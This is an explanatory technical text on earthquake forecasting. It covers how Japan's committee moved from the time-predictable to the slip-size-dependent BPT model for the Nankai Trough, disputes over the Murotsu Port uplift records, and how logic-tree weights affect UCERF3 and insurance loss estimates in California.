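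To apply it, a forecaster needs a measure of each earthquake's size. The Committee uses the uplift at Murotsu Port, a harbour near the tip of the Muroto peninsula on Shikoku, where the land rises in great earthquakes and slowly sinks between them. The table shows the uplifts that the Committee used until 2025. Where the eastern and western parts of the trough broke at different times, the Committee treats them as one event and averages the dates.

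| Earthquake | Uplift at Murotsu | Years until the next | Uplift divided by years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1707 | 1.80 m | 147 | 12.2 mm a year |
| 1854 | 1.20 m | 91 | 13.2 mm a year |
| 1944 and 1946 | 1.15 m | Not yet known | |

The evidence for the model is in the last column, where the rates should match if the wait is proportional to the uplift, and they nearly do. The first two earthquakes raised the port by a total of 3.00 metres, and the third came 238 years after the first, which gives a rate of 12.6 millimetres a year. At that rate, the third earthquake's uplift of 1.15 metres corresponds to a wait of 91 years, so the next earthquake would be due around 2037. The Committee's estimate of the wait was 88.2 years. Averaging the intervals since 1361 gives 117 years, which would put the next earthquake in the 2060s.

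The Committee turned the expected date into a probability with the BPT formula, using a mean interval of 88.2 years and an aperiodicity of 0.20 or 0.24. For January 2013, 67 years after the last earthquakes, the formula gives 69 and 64 percent, which the Committee published as 60 to 70 percent. For January 2025 it gives 82 and 75 percent, which both round to 80. The probability rose that month from between 70 and 80 percent to "around 80%" (The Japan Times), only because another year had passed without an earthquake.

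### The probability in the explanatory notes

The Committee first used the time-predictable model in 2001, when it still assessed the eastern and western parts of the trough separately. Kenji Satake, who chaired the Committee's subcommittee on methods, gives the predicted intervals as 86.4 and 90.1 years in a 2026 monograph of the Seismological Society of Japan.

After the 2011 Tohoku earthquake, the Committee revised the evaluation. The second edition, published in 2013, treats the whole trough as one source because past earthquakes broke such different parts of it. The Committee also adopted a rule to present experts' differing interpretations of the data side by side.

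It followed this rule only in the explanatory notes, where the ordinary BPT model, which uses the dates of past earthquakes but not their sizes, gave 10 to 30 percent. The main text gave only the 60 to 70 percent figure. The Headquarters later acknowledged that the Committee had not judged the time-predictable model to be better. No established model explained how the trough behaves, so the Committee kept the 2001 model.

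Precedent had settled the disagreement, and the yearly updates kept that decision in place. Each January the Committee recalculated the time-predictable probability but left the BPT probability at its 2013 value. According to a Headquarters working summary, an update would have raised the BPT range to 20 to 40 percent by 2025, but the Committee never published one. In logic-tree terms, the time-predictable model had a weight of 1 for twelve years, although the Committee had no scientific reason to prefer it.

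Committee members and other experts objected to leaving the BPT probability out of the main text, and politicians asked about it in the Diet, Japan's parliament. The Headquarters cites both as reasons for the 2025 change, but a paper about the harbour prompted the review itself.

### The harbour measurements

In *Examination of Uplift at the Murotsu Port*, Hashimoto, Ozawa and Kano (2024) went back to the sources for the 1707 uplift and concluded that the port could have risen by anything from 1.4 to 2.4 metres.

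The Kubono family served as harbour guards at Murotsu in the Edo period. Their papers give the water depth before and after the earthquake, and the difference is the uplift. But the later depth dates from about 50 years after the earthquake, so slow ground movements or building work in the harbour may have altered it. Nobody knows for certain which measuring rod the surveyors used either. The uplift comes to between 1.7 and 1.9 metres if they used the rod of the domain's construction office, but only 1.4 to 1.5 metres if they used the rod of its land office.

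A second source, the chronicle 万変記, gives an uplift of seven or eight *shaku* (2.1 to 2.4 metres). It seems to report hearsay, but the compiler wrote soon after the earthquake and may have had access to official information.

Nakata and Shimazaki, who had proposed the model in 1980, defended the original value of 1.8 metres. They argued that surveyors normally used the construction office's rod. According to a Headquarters comparison of their arguments, the two sides also disagreed about where the depth measurements came from. Hashimoto's group pointed out that the Kubono papers contain only a copy of a village official's record. Nakata and Shimazaki answered that measuring the harbour had never been the Kubono family's job, because the domain kept its own officials there. Hashimoto's group published a reply, and the dispute continues.

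According to its 2025 report, the Committee handled the dispute by weighting the possible readings. It saw no clear reason to prefer either document or either rod, so it gave each of the four readings for 1707 a weight of 1/4. Their central values are 1.80, 1.45, 2.25 and 1.80 metres, which average 1.83. For 1854 it gave two documents equal weights and, because neither includes an error, used the largest error from the 1707 readings. For 1946 it corrected two sets of modern measurements for location, tides and movement before and after the earthquake.

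| Earthquake | Uplift used until 2025 | Revised average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1707 | 1.80 m | 1.83 m | 0.51 m |
| 1854 | 1.20 m | 1.13 m | 0.52 m |
| 1946 | 1.15 m | 1.02 m | 0.06 m |

The revised averages fit the time-predictable model even better than the old ones. Both completed intervals now imply 12.4 millimetres a year, and a simple calculation like the one above would put the next earthquake in 2028. The match is partly luck, because within one standard deviation the 1854 uplift could have been anywhere from 0.61 to 1.65 metres, giving a rate of about 7 to 18 millimetres a year.

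### Doubts about the model itself

Even perfect measurements of the harbour would not settle whether the wait for the next earthquake depends on the size of the last one. Critics also complained that the Committee used a special model for the Nankai Trough alone and that this inflated the probability. The Committee used the model only there because no other trench has a comparable record of uplift. But this meant that Japan's most prominent earthquake probability was not comparable with the others, such as the 85 percent off Nemuro, which comes from the ordinary BPT model.

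The evidence for the time-predictable model is thin. Shimazaki and Nakata based it on only three cases, including the Nankai Trough. In 2012 Rubinstein and colleagues found that small repeating earthquakes did not follow it. For the trough itself, Scholz reported that the model fails if the record goes back to 684, while Kumagai found that it works over the same period if one leaves out the 1605 earthquake.

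The port also sinks too slowly to match the uplifts. If it sinks as strain builds up and an earthquake reverses the movement, the uplifts imply that it should sink about 11 millimetres a year, but surveys show only 5 to 7. At 7 millimetres a year, the port would take 146 years to sink by the 1.02 metres it rose in 1946.

Long-term uplift explains part of this mismatch. The geodesist Takuya Nishimura told the methods subcommittee that old shorelines, now well above the sea, show Muroto rising by about 2 millimetres a year. This rise offsets some of the sinking caused by the build-up of strain. Adding it to the 7 millimetres gives 9 millimetres a year and a wait of 113 years, which is still longer than the model predicts. The Committee adds that the surveys cover only recent decades and that slow flow in the rocks below may affect the rate.

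Finally, uplift at one harbour may be a poor measure of earthquakes along a trough 700 kilometres long. The 1707 earthquake broke a much larger area than those of the 1940s, but the uplift at Murotsu depends mostly on how far the fault slipped nearby.

### The slip-size-dependent model

The Committee's old method was also inconsistent. It combined the BPT formula, which assumes that every earthquake returns the load on the fault to the same level, with a mean interval from a model that assumes it does not. The statistician Yosihiko Ogata had worked out a consistent version in 2002, and the Committee adopted it in 2025 as the slip-size-dependent BPT model. This model keeps the random disturbances of ordinary BPT, but a larger earthquake reduces the load by more, so more must build up before the next one.

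The formula for the interval stays the same, but its mean μ and aperiodicity α now depend on u, the uplift in the last earthquake:

μ = βu and α² = (β/u)γ²

Here β is the time needed to make up each millimetre of uplift, and γ is the strength of the random disturbances. If the last earthquake was twice as large, the mean wait is twice as long and the aperiodicity falls by a factor of √2, because the disturbances have more time to cancel out. If all earthquakes are the same size, the model reduces to ordinary BPT.

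The Committee estimated β and γ with Bayesian statistics. It began with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before looking at the data. It then multiplied this by the likelihood, which measures how well each value explains the data:

L = f(147) × f(91) × [1 − F(79)]

The first two factors are the probability densities of the two completed intervals, each calculated with the uplift at its start. The third is the probability of at least 79 years without an earthquake, which is how long the trough had been quiet by January 2025. The uplifts also vary, according to the distributions from the harbour records. The Committee drew 100,000 sets of values from the resulting posterior distribution and calculated a probability for each. The published range is a 70 percent credible interval, so it contains 70 percent of the posterior distribution.

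For ordinary BPT, the Committee used the same approach with a standard prior, proportional to 1/(μα²), that assumes little. Such a prior was not practical for the new model, which is fitted to only two completed intervals and very uncertain uplifts. The Committee therefore had to use informative priors, and the choice of these priors affects the result.

### Choosing the priors

The methods subcommittee discussed the priors in January 2025, according to the Committee's minutes, *第6回長期確率評価手法検討分科会（第二期）議事概要* (2025). There was little direct evidence about γ, so the members looked for values that would produce a familiar range of α. One member, the statistician Shunichi Nomura, had studied α on inland faults. In *活断層のずれ情報を利用したBPT過程による地震発生確率のベイズ型予測について*, Nomura and Ogata had criticised the Committee for applying a single value of 0.24 to every such fault, and proposed that each fault have its own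 value, drawn from a shared distribution. The STAR-E Project (2025), a Japanese earthquake-statistics programme, points out that the 2025 model builds on this line of work. But at the meeting, Nomura doubted that values from inland faults applied to a trench.

Without the uplift data, the last three earthquakes give an α of 0.34. Naoshi Hirata, who chairs the Committee, suggested including values up to that figure so that nobody would reopen the argument. The seismologist Masatoshi Miyazawa worried that matching α to old values would reproduce the old results. The statistician Yoshikazu Terada replied that the uncertainty in the uplifts would widen the range. The final prior for γ corresponds to an α of about 0.2 to 0.4.

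The prior for β matters more, since β sets the expected date. Nomura wanted to base it on evidence other than the earthquake intervals, because the calculation would use those intervals later. The subcommittee added the 2 millimetres of long-term rise a year to the 8 millimetres of sinking and got about 10.

In the final report, the Committee instead set the width of the prior from a possible range of 5 to 18 millimetres a year and centred it on 10.5 millimetres a year, the value that made the data most probable under the model. This uses the same earthquakes twice, once to centre the prior and again in the likelihood. The likelihood therefore hardly changes the estimate. For an uplift of 1.02 metres, the prior implies a mean interval of 97 years, and the posterior mean is 95.9 years.

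Ogata set his priors in a similar way in 2002, and the subcommittee's independent figure of 10 millimetres suggests that the centre of the Committee's prior is reasonable. But the Committee could have chosen a different centre. It defined the prior in years per millimetre, and the middle of the possible range on that scale corresponds to a mean interval of 131 years. Centring the prior there would have lowered the probability.

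### Where the gap comes from

The Committee published results for five periods, all starting in January 2025.

| Period | Slip-size-dependent BPT | Ordinary BPT |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Almost 0 to 40% | 0.07 to 9% |
| 20 years | 20 to 80% | 6 to 30% |
| 30 years | 60 to 90% or higher | 20 to 50% |
| 40 years | 80 to 90% or higher | 40 to 70% |
| 50 years | 90% or higher | 60 to 90% |

The two ranges overlap at 10, 20 and 50 years but not at 30 or 40. Japan's standard 30-year period is therefore one of the two where the choice of model matters most.

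Most of the gap comes from the mean interval, which is 95.9 years in the new model and 117.4 in ordinary BPT. With each model's average values of μ and α, the BPT formula gives 77 percent for the new model and 37 percent for ordinary BPT. Changing only the mean interval to 95.9 years raises the ordinary BPT result to 72 percent. The new model's smaller α, 0.17 instead of 0.20, accounts for the rest.

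The two published ranges are also based on different sets of earthquakes. The new model requires uplift data, so it uses only the last three earthquakes, while the BPT range uses all six since 1361. The Committee's report includes BPT results for other sets of earthquakes, which help separate the effect of the data from that of the model.

| Model | Earthquakes | Mean interval | 30-year range | Average |
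|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BPT | Six since 1361 | 117 years | 20 to 50% | About 40% |
| Ordinary BPT | Since 1361, without 1605 | 151 years | 4 to 30% | About 20% |
| Ordinary BPT | Last three | 133 years | 6 to 40% | About 30% |
| Slip-size-dependent BPT | Last three, with uplifts | 96 years | 60 to 90% or higher | About 70% |

For the same three earthquakes, switching to the model that uses uplift raises the average from about 30 to about 70 percent, a larger gap than the one between the published results.

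The lower probability also depends on a disputed choice, which is to include the earthquake of 1605. That earthquake caused a large tsunami but little shaking, and some researchers think it happened outside the Nankai Trough. The Committee included it because it wanted to use as much reliable data as possible, and because the trough's earthquakes vary anyway. Leaving it out would halve the average. The Committee says leaving it out might become the better choice if research shows that the earthquake was unrelated to the trough.

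### Two ranges and a recommendation

The Committee says that current science cannot show which model is better, and that the order in which it lists the probabilities means nothing. Testing the models properly would take far more earthquakes than the record contains. Both probabilities fall in the Committee's highest rank, and it strongly recommends that officials tell residents the rank. It advises officials who need a number to stress 60 to 90 percent or higher, on the principle of "act when in doubt". The Headquarters adds that this range includes the old 80 percent, so existing disaster plans remain valid.

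The advice makes sense if preparing too little is worse than preparing too much, but that is a judgement about consequences, not about how likely the earthquake is. An official who follows the advice will in effect give the higher forecast a weight of 1, even though the Committee considers the two forecasts equally credible.

Local officials were unhappy with the two probabilities. Tokyo Weekender quoted the mayor of Shizuoka, Takashi Namba, who called the large difference between them "extremely confusing" and asked the national government for a clearer explanation. Tatsuya Ito, the mayor of Tokoname in Aichi Prefecture, feared that the wider range would make residents less alert. An official in Kochi expected to focus on the higher probability. Some news reports did the same, including Xinhua's *Japan gov't panel revises chance of megaquake in Nankai Trough*, which gave only the higher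 range.

The main text now at least includes the lower range, and the Headquarters has said it will update both ranges every year. Jiji Press reported several changes from the January 2026 review, but none for the Nankai Trough. Satake's article of April 2026 still gives the two ranges from 2025. Another year without an earthquake adds only one or two percentage points to each model's central result, which is usually too little to show after rounding.

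### What a single number would look like

As an illustration, take 0.75 and 0.35 as the midpoints of the two ranges. If the slip-size-dependent model has a weight of w, the average is

P = 0.75w + 0.35(1 − w) = 0.35 + 0.40w

| Weight on the slip-size-dependent model | From the midpoints | From the Committee's averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

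The last column uses the Committee's own rounded averages of 0.70 and 0.40 instead. With equal weights, both methods give 0.55. Every result in the table falls in the highest rank, so an average would not have changed the Committee's main message.

The Committee says it did not combine the models because it cannot rank them. But it could not rank the readings of the harbour records either, and it gave those equal weights. The 2020 hazard maps also use equal weights for the renewal and Poisson models along the eastern margin of the Japan Sea. One possible defence of this difference is that the new model needs a distribution for the uplift in order to run, whereas the two probabilities are final results and can be reported separately.

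A press release can report the two probabilities separately, but the national hazard maps and insurers need a single probability for the trough. If the Committee does not choose a weight, the people who use its forecasts have to, and most of them know less than the Committee about the evidence from Murotsu Port.

The objections to publishing 55 percent are mostly about how people would read it. The figure falls in the gap between the two published ranges, so publishing it would present a value that neither model favours as the most likely one. It would also look like a sharp fall from 80 percent, although the danger had not changed. And with only a single number, readers could easily forget that the models were weighted equally because there was no evidence for any other weights.

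Combining the two ranges into one of 20 to 90 percent would be worse. JST calls that reading incorrect because the ranges come from separate calculations. Each contains 70 percent of one model's results, and nobody has worked out what share the combined range would contain. Combining them would also hide the most useful information in the two results, that the probability depends largely on whether the smaller size of the 1946 earthquake means a shorter wait for the next one.

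The Committee could have published the average as well as the two ranges, and stated the weights so that readers who disagreed could substitute their own. California's forecasters similarly publish a mean with the lowest and highest results from their branches. The Committee would have had to defend a weight of 0.5, but it already has to defend its advice to stress the higher range, which favours one model.

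## How far the forecast moves when the weights change

In the Nankai illustration, raising one model's weight from 0.50 to 0.75 moved the average by about ten percentage points, because the two models were 40 points apart. The same calculation works for any choice on a logic tree. In UCERF3, some disputes over weights matter much more than others, and which ones matter most depends on whether the forecast is for a single fault, a city region or an insurer's losses.

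### Changing one choice at a time

To find out how much a choice matters, the forecaster fixes it at one alternative, averages over all the other choices with their usual weights, and repeats this for each alternative. UCERF3's four deformation models, for example, give four means. The overall forecast is their weighted average:

P̄ = Σ wₖ P̄ₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of alternative k, and P̄ₖ is the mean with the choice fixed at k. Moving an amount of weight δ from alternative 1 to alternative 2 therefore changes the forecast by

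ΔP̄ = δ × (P̄₂ − P̄₁)

For the example fault 100 years after its last earthquake, the Poisson model gives a probability of 0.18 and the BPT model gives 0.28. Moving 0.2 of the weight from Poisson to BPT raises the average by 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02, from 0.24 to 0.26. A much larger disagreement about the aperiodicity α can have less effect. At this point in the cycle, α = 0.3 gives 0.29 and α = 0.7 gives 0.26, so moving half of the weight on α from one to the other changes the average by less than 0.01.

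The formula is exact when one choice changes, but the effects of changing several choices are not additive. After 150 years without an earthquake, BPT gives 0.49 with α = 0.3 and 0.26 with α = 0.7. Moving 0.1 of the weight from one α to the other changes the average by 0.014 if BPT has a weight of 0.6, but by 0.023 if BPT has all the weight. A test that changes one choice at a time can therefore understate that choice's effect for someone who would also change the other weights.

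### Probabilities for two city regions and a fault

The table gives UCERF3's probabilities of an earthquake of M 6.7 or more in the 30 years from 2014. The last two columns show what the mean would be if all the weight went to the Poisson model or to the three renewal branches together.

| | Mean | Lowest to highest branch | Poisson only | Renewal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco region | 0.72 | 0.52–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
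| Los Angeles region | 0.60 | 0.28–0.92 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Southern San Andreas fault | 0.53 | 0.17–0.93 | 0.37 | 0.57 |

The last two columns follow from the probability gains that Field and colleagues publish. For the San Francisco region, the gain is 1.12, so the Poisson branches average 0.72 / 1.12 = 0.64. They have a weight of 0.2, so the renewal branches average (0.72 − 0.2 × 0.64) / 0.8 = 0.74.

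Changing the weights on this tree cannot move the San Francisco region's mean probability below 0.52 or above 0.94, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest values being averaged. Reaching either limit would require putting all the weight on the most extreme branches. A more plausible change, rejecting elastic rebound altogether and giving the Poisson model a weight of 1, would lower the region's probability by only eight percentage points.

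The same change would lower the probability for the southern San Andreas fault by 16 points. Most of that fault has gone a long time without a large earthquake, so the renewal models raise its probability considerably. A region also contains faults that have broken recently, and the renewal models lower the probability on those. Its total also includes earthquakes off the mapped faults, which UCERF3 treats as a Poisson process on every branch.

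The same change in a weight can even have opposite effects at different magnitudes. For earthquakes of M 7.7 or more in the San Francisco region, the mean is 0.10 and the gain is 0.80, so the Poisson branches average roughly 0.13 and the renewal branches 0.09. The renewal average is lower because the 1906 earthquake broke the northern San Andreas fault. More weight on Poisson would lower the region's probability of an M 6.7 earthquake but raise its probability of an M 7.7 one.

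For California as a whole, the weights make almost no difference at M 6.7, since even the lowest branch gives a probability of 0.97. They matter more at M 8, where the mean probability is 0.07 but the branches range from almost zero to 0.32.

How a forecaster counts earthquakes can matter more than the weights. *Exceedance Probabilities for Large Earthquakes From DIY Local Earthquake Ensemble Nowcasting* (2026) uses two official figures for Los Angeles as benchmarks, 67 percent from UCERF2 and 60 percent from UCERF3. UCERF2's documentation counted each rupture in proportion to how much of it lay inside the region, whereas Field and colleagues count every rupture that enters the region. With their method and a small addition for aftershocks, UCERF2 gives 80 percent, so the drop from UCERF2 to UCERF3 is 20 points instead of seven.

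### Which choices matter most

Field and colleagues also tested each of the eight choices on every fault subsection. They divided each subsection's probabilities under each alternative by that subsection's overall mean, then calculated the standard deviation of the ratios across subsections. They did a similar test for the two city regions. The table shows the standard deviations and the order of influence in each region, where 1 is the most influential and an equals sign marks a rough tie.

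| Choice | Standard deviation on fault subsections | Rank, San Francisco | Rank, Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformation model | 0.69 | 4 | 5= |
| Scaling relation | 0.26 | 3 | 3= |
| Probability model | 0.23 | 2 | 2 |
| Total rate of M 5 and above | 0.09 or less | 1 | 1 |
| Largest earthquake off the mapped faults | 0.09 or less | 5 | 5= |
| Map of earthquakes off the mapped faults | 0.09 or less | 6 | 3= |
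| Slip pattern | 0.09 or less | 7 | 7= |
| Fault model | 0.09 or less | 8 | 7= |

On individual stretches of fault, the deformation model matters far more than any other choice. If the eight choices are treated as independent, the slip rates it supplies account for about three quarters of their combined variance. But this test counts every subsection equally, and many belong to slow, little-studied faults whose slip rates are poorly known. The deformation model probably matters less on the faults that contribute most to the danger.

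The direction of the change also varies by location. On the northern San Andreas fault, the Geologic and Zeng models give relatively high probabilities, while NeoKinema and the averaged block model give low ones. Moving weight to NeoKinema and the averaged block model would therefore lower the forecast there, but raise it on faults where they assign more slip.

In both city regions, the deformation model becomes less influential than the total rate of earthquakes, the probability model and the scaling relation. Field and colleagues suggest that slip rates may be relatively well known in these areas, or that differences between neighbouring faults cancel out. For example, one model might give two parallel faults rates of 0.006 and 0.002 earthquakes a year, while another swaps the two rates. With Poisson probabilities, the 30-year chance of an earthquake would fall from 0.16 to 0.06 on the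 first fault and rise from 0.06 to 0.16 on the second, but the chance of an earthquake on at least one of them would be 0.21 under both models.

By contrast, the total rate of M 5 earthquakes has only a minor influence on the probabilities for individual faults but the largest influence on those for both regions. This is partly because the regional probabilities include earthquakes off the mapped faults, which the fault calculations leave out. UCERF3's skewed weights on the three possible rates therefore affect the two headline regional probabilities more than its weights on the deformation models do.

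This order applies only to earthquakes of M 6.7 or more. Field and colleagues expect the deformation models to rank above the total rate at higher magnitudes, such as above M 7.7. They also warn that the order will differ for someone designing a house in Sacramento, strengthening the San Francisco Bay Bridge or laying a pipeline across the San Andreas fault, and they provide code for users to run their own tests.

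Some uses may also call for different weights. In early work on a version of UCERF3 that includes aftershocks and other triggered earthquakes, Field and colleagues found that the Poisson branch did not fit with the new component. In a short-term forecast based on that version, the Poisson branch might therefore need a weight below its present 0.2.

### Reweighting the Coachella section

The Coachella section, at the southern end of the San Andreas fault, is a good test of the weight on elastic rebound. It last ruptured around 1680, so by 2014 it had gone 334 years without rupturing, about twice its mean interval. UCERF3 gives it a 30-year probability of 0.268 for M 6.7 or more, compared with 0.143 on the Poisson branches, a gain of 1.86.

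In UCERF2, the gain on this section was only 1.43. The total weight on elastic rebound was also lower, at 0.63 compared with 0.80 in UCERF3. Field and colleagues say that UCERF3 would have a gain of 1.46 with the UCERF2 weight, and conclude that the higher weight helps explain the higher gains.

Their figure matches the simple proportion 1.86 × 0.63 / 0.80 = 1.46. But this calculation scales down the whole forecast, including the part from the Poisson branch. It reduces the renewal weight to 0.63 and the Poisson weight from 0.20 to about 0.16, so the weights add up to only 0.79. The calculation treats the remaining 0.21 as if it belonged to branches that gave no chance of an earthquake.

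To keep the total at 1, the forecaster has to give the freed weight to another branch. The Poisson branch has a gain of 1 by definition, so the average gain G of the renewal branches follows from

0.80G + 0.20 × 1 = 1.86

which gives G = 2.075. With the old weight on elastic rebound and the rest on Poisson, the gain is

0.63 × 2.075 + 0.37 × 1 = 1.68

The difference between 1.68 and 1.46 is the missing 0.21 of weight multiplied by the Poisson gain of 1. The old weight lowers the forecast probability for Coachella from 0.27 to 0.24, whereas simple proportion would lower it to 0.21.

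UCERF2 split the remaining weight between the empirical model, which reduced earthquake rates to match the recent quiet and got 0.30, and Poisson, which got 0.07. If the empirical model had halved the rate on this section, the model's gain would have been about 0.5, and UCERF3 with these weights would have a gain of 0.63 × 2.075 + 0.07 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 1.53. A gain of 1.46 would require the empirical model to cut the rate by about 70 percent, more than the 50 percent drop that an earlier working group had estimated for the Bay region.

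The change in weights therefore contributes to the higher gain, but less than the published calculation suggests. Moving weight from renewal to Poisson accounts for 0.18 of the 0.43 difference between the two versions. Restoring the empirical model with a halved rate would raise the amount accounted for to 0.33. The rest must come from other changes, such as the new way of calculating elastic-rebound probabilities.

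Even a large change in this weight has a modest effect compared with the other uncertainties. Putting all the weight on Poisson would give a Coachella probability of 0.14, and putting it all on the renewal branches would give 0.30, while the full set of branches runs from 0.07 to 0.60. In simulations, the UCERF3 method also produces about 10 percent too many earthquakes in the long run. Correcting for this would lower the Coachella probability from 0.27 to 0.24, as would going back to the old weight. Field and colleagues did not correct for the excess because it is small compared with the range of the branches.

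### Page and Carlson on the Bay region forecast

All these calculations assume that a weighted average is a good way to combine the models. In *Methodologies for Earthquake Hazard Assessment* (2006), Morgan Page and Jean Carlson questioned this assumption for the 2002 to 2031 Bay region forecast, which averaged five probability models.

One criticism of averaging the models is that it ignores how strongly they depend on one another and leaves the final estimate too uncertain. Suppose two models put a region's probability at 0.5 and 0.7, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Mixing their distributions with equal weights gives 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.14, wider than either model alone. If the models were independent measurements of the same quantity, combining them would give 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.07. Earthquake models share much of their data, so treating them as independent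 would make the result look too certain. But the branch weights don't show how much the models share.

The wider result is safer if one of the models may be wrong. Averaging two measurements can reduce their random errors, but averaging a right theory with a wrong one does not make the result more precise. Page and Carlson's objection is therefore stronger for models that are variations on one idea, such as BPT and the lognormal model, than for the choice between Poisson and elastic rebound.

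Page and Carlson also objected that the group had based the weights on data, which can systematically bias the combined forecast. The results even depended on the arbitrary order in which the group listed the models. This is a serious fault because the order adds no evidence about earthquakes. Moving weight between the finished branches would not have revealed it, since the problem arose before the group applied the weights to the tree.

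### Trimming the tree for insured losses

Insurers need estimates of their possible earthquake losses, and calculating these adds more choices to the tree. Porter, Milner and Field (2024), in *Trimming the UCERF3-TD logic tree*, combined UCERF3's 5,760 branches with two maps of soil conditions, five models of ground shaking and three levels of extra uncertainty about the shaking, giving 172,800 complete models. They then looked for choices they could fix at one alternative without changing the distribution of losses.

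The size of large losses matters because insurers cover them by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Porter and colleagues point out that the tree's estimates can be wrong by a factor of three or more in either direction, and that reinsurance can take half of an insurer's budget. An insurer that buys a third of the reinsurance it needs may be unable to pay its claims, while one that buys three times what it needs has to double its premiums and may lose customers.

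The team tested the method on a portfolio of Californian houses that resembles the California Earthquake Authority's and would cost $483 billion to rebuild. They considered the average yearly repair cost and the losses expected once in 100, 250, 400, 550 and 2,500 years. They ignored deductibles, so the losses are repair costs rather than insurance claims.

The search fixes one choice at a time. At each step, the computer tests every alternative for each remaining choice and fixes the one that changes the distribution of losses least. A smaller tree passes if its mean loss and relative spread (the standard deviation divided by the mean) are both within 5 percent of the full tree's, and if a standard statistical test shows no significant difference between the two distributions.

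The team's 2020 draft, *Model Order Reduction for UCERF3-TD for Loss Exceedance*, lists every step. The table shows the smallest tree that passed for each loss measure.

| Loss | Mean, full tree | Models left | Choices left open | Error in mean | Error in relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly average | $0.44 billion | 720 | Scaling relation, total rate, off-fault map, probability model, soil map, extra shaking uncertainty | −1% | −4% |
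| Once in 100 years | $9.2 billion | 7,200 | All except the fault model, largest off-fault earthquake and probability model | 0% | 1% |
| Once in 250 years | $15.1 billion | 600 | Deformation model, scaling relation, off-fault map, shaking model, extra shaking uncertainty | −1% | −1% |
| Once in 400 years | $18.8 billion | 15 | Shaking model, extra shaking uncertainty | 0% | −3% |
| Once in 550 years | $21.7 billion | 15 | Shaking model, extra shaking uncertainty | 3% | −5% |
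| Once in 2,500 years | $37.5 billion | 600 | Scaling relation, off-fault map, probability model, shaking model, extra shaking uncertainty | −1% | −3% |

The extra shaking uncertainty stayed in the tree in every case, and the choice of shaking model stayed in all but the yearly average. The choices of largest off-fault earthquake and fault model were always removed. At the levels the Authority uses for its reinsurance, between once in 400 and once in 550 years, none of UCERF3's own eight choices remained. A calculation that takes 24 hours with the full tree would take about eight seconds with 15 models.

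The 15-model trees passed partly by luck. For the 400-year loss, fixing the deformation model at NeoKinema made the mean 6 percent too low, so the resulting 60-model tree failed. Fixing the probability model at high aperiodicity then raised the mean by about the same amount, and the smaller tree passed. These errors may not cancel for a different set of houses. The statistical test also becomes more lenient as the tree shrinks. It allows the two cumulative distributions to differ by at most 0.008 after the first cut, but by up to 0.42 with 15 models.

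The size of the reduced tree also depends on the error limits the team set. For the 100-year loss, allowing a 10 percent error in the relative spread instead of 5 percent would cut the tree from 7,200 models to 180. So some of the choices kept under the 5 percent limit are only slightly more influential than the ones the team removed.

The weights on a choice may still matter even if the insurer can fix that choice. The search selects the alternative that best matches the full tree, which is usually near the middle. Fixing the total rate of M 5 earthquakes at 7.9 a year often changes little, but this does not show that fixing it at 6.5 or 9.6 would have as little effect. Late in the search for the yearly average, fixing the rate at 7.9 lowered the mean loss by 6 percent. Most of this drop probably comes from the skewed weights, which make the average rate 8.3, about 5 percent higher than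 7.9.

Adding choices to a tree can also change which ones matter. In an earlier study, *Trimming a Hazard Logic Tree with a New Model-Order-Reduction Technique*, Porter, Field and Milner (2017) reduced the tree for yearly losses to 60 models. The full tree had only 57,600 models because it did not include the extra shaking uncertainty. With that choice added, the smallest tree that passed had 720 models.

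Field, Milner and Porter, in *Assessing the Value of Removing Earthquake-Hazard-Related Epistemic Uncertainties*, also found that the extra shaking uncertainty has the most influence on average yearly losses in California. The total rate of M 5 earthquakes was also influential. But earthquake clustering, which includes aftershocks, can matter much more than any choice they tested. UCERF3's long-term tree has no branch for clustering, so changing its weights cannot show this effect.

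### Why a homeowner and an insurer may need different weights

The extra shaking uncertainty is included because the five shaking models probably agree too closely, since their teams worked together and shared data. It has three branches, with weights of 0.185, 0.63 and 0.185. One outer branch lowers the predicted shaking everywhere in California, and the other raises it everywhere.

This is a reasonable way to represent the uncertainty for a single house, but it can exaggerate the uncertainty in a statewide insurer's total loss, as Field and colleagues warned about the fault branches in the 2023 forecast.

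If each outer branch raises or lowers expected losses by 50 percent, the standard deviation is 0.5 × √0.37, or 30 percent, both for one house and for the whole state. If the state instead consists of ten regions with equal expected losses and independent errors, the uncertainty for one house is still 30 percent, but for the statewide total it falls to 30 / √10, or about 10 percent.

The insurer could get the right statewide figure from the same three branches by cutting each outer weight from 0.185 to 0.0185. This would not change the mean, because the two outer branches balance each other. But a homeowner who used these weights would think the loss estimate for their house was three times more certain than it is.

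Real errors are partly correlated between regions, so a suitable weight for the insurer probably lies between 0.0185 and 0.185. The finding that this uncertainty dominates statewide losses therefore depends partly on the assumption that errors are identical across the state.

Porter and colleagues warn that a smaller portfolio might depend more on local uncertainties, such as the difference between the two fault maps. The choice of map was one of the first to be removed in every statewide test, but it could matter a great deal to an insurer whose customers all live in one part of California, near a fault drawn differently on the two maps.

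## Testing the weights against data and earthquakes

Forecasters can check branch weights against what faults do after the forecast. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the outcome, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

wᵢ′ = wᵢLᵢ / Σ wⱼLⱼ

Here wᵢ is the old weight of model i, wᵢ′ is the new one, and Lᵢ is the probability that model i gave to what happened.

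Suppose two equally weighted models put the chance of an earthquake on a fault in the next 30 years at 0.5 and 0.2. If the earthquake happens, the first model's weight rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.10) = 0.71. If it does not, the probabilities of that outcome under the two models were 0.5 and 0.8, so the first model's weight falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.40) = 0.38. Both models are still credible after 30 years in either case.

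### How slowly one fault decides between models

Real disputes often involve models that are closer together, and then an earthquake changes the weights even less.

| Models and their 30-year probabilities | First model's weight now | After an earthquake | After 30 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hypothetical models, 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| BPT and Poisson on the example fault, 0.28 and 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
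| Slip-size-dependent and ordinary BPT for the Nankai Trough, 0.70 and 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.33 |

Even a great earthquake in the Nankai Trough would therefore not settle the dispute over the harbour at Murotsu, although its exact date would add some information.

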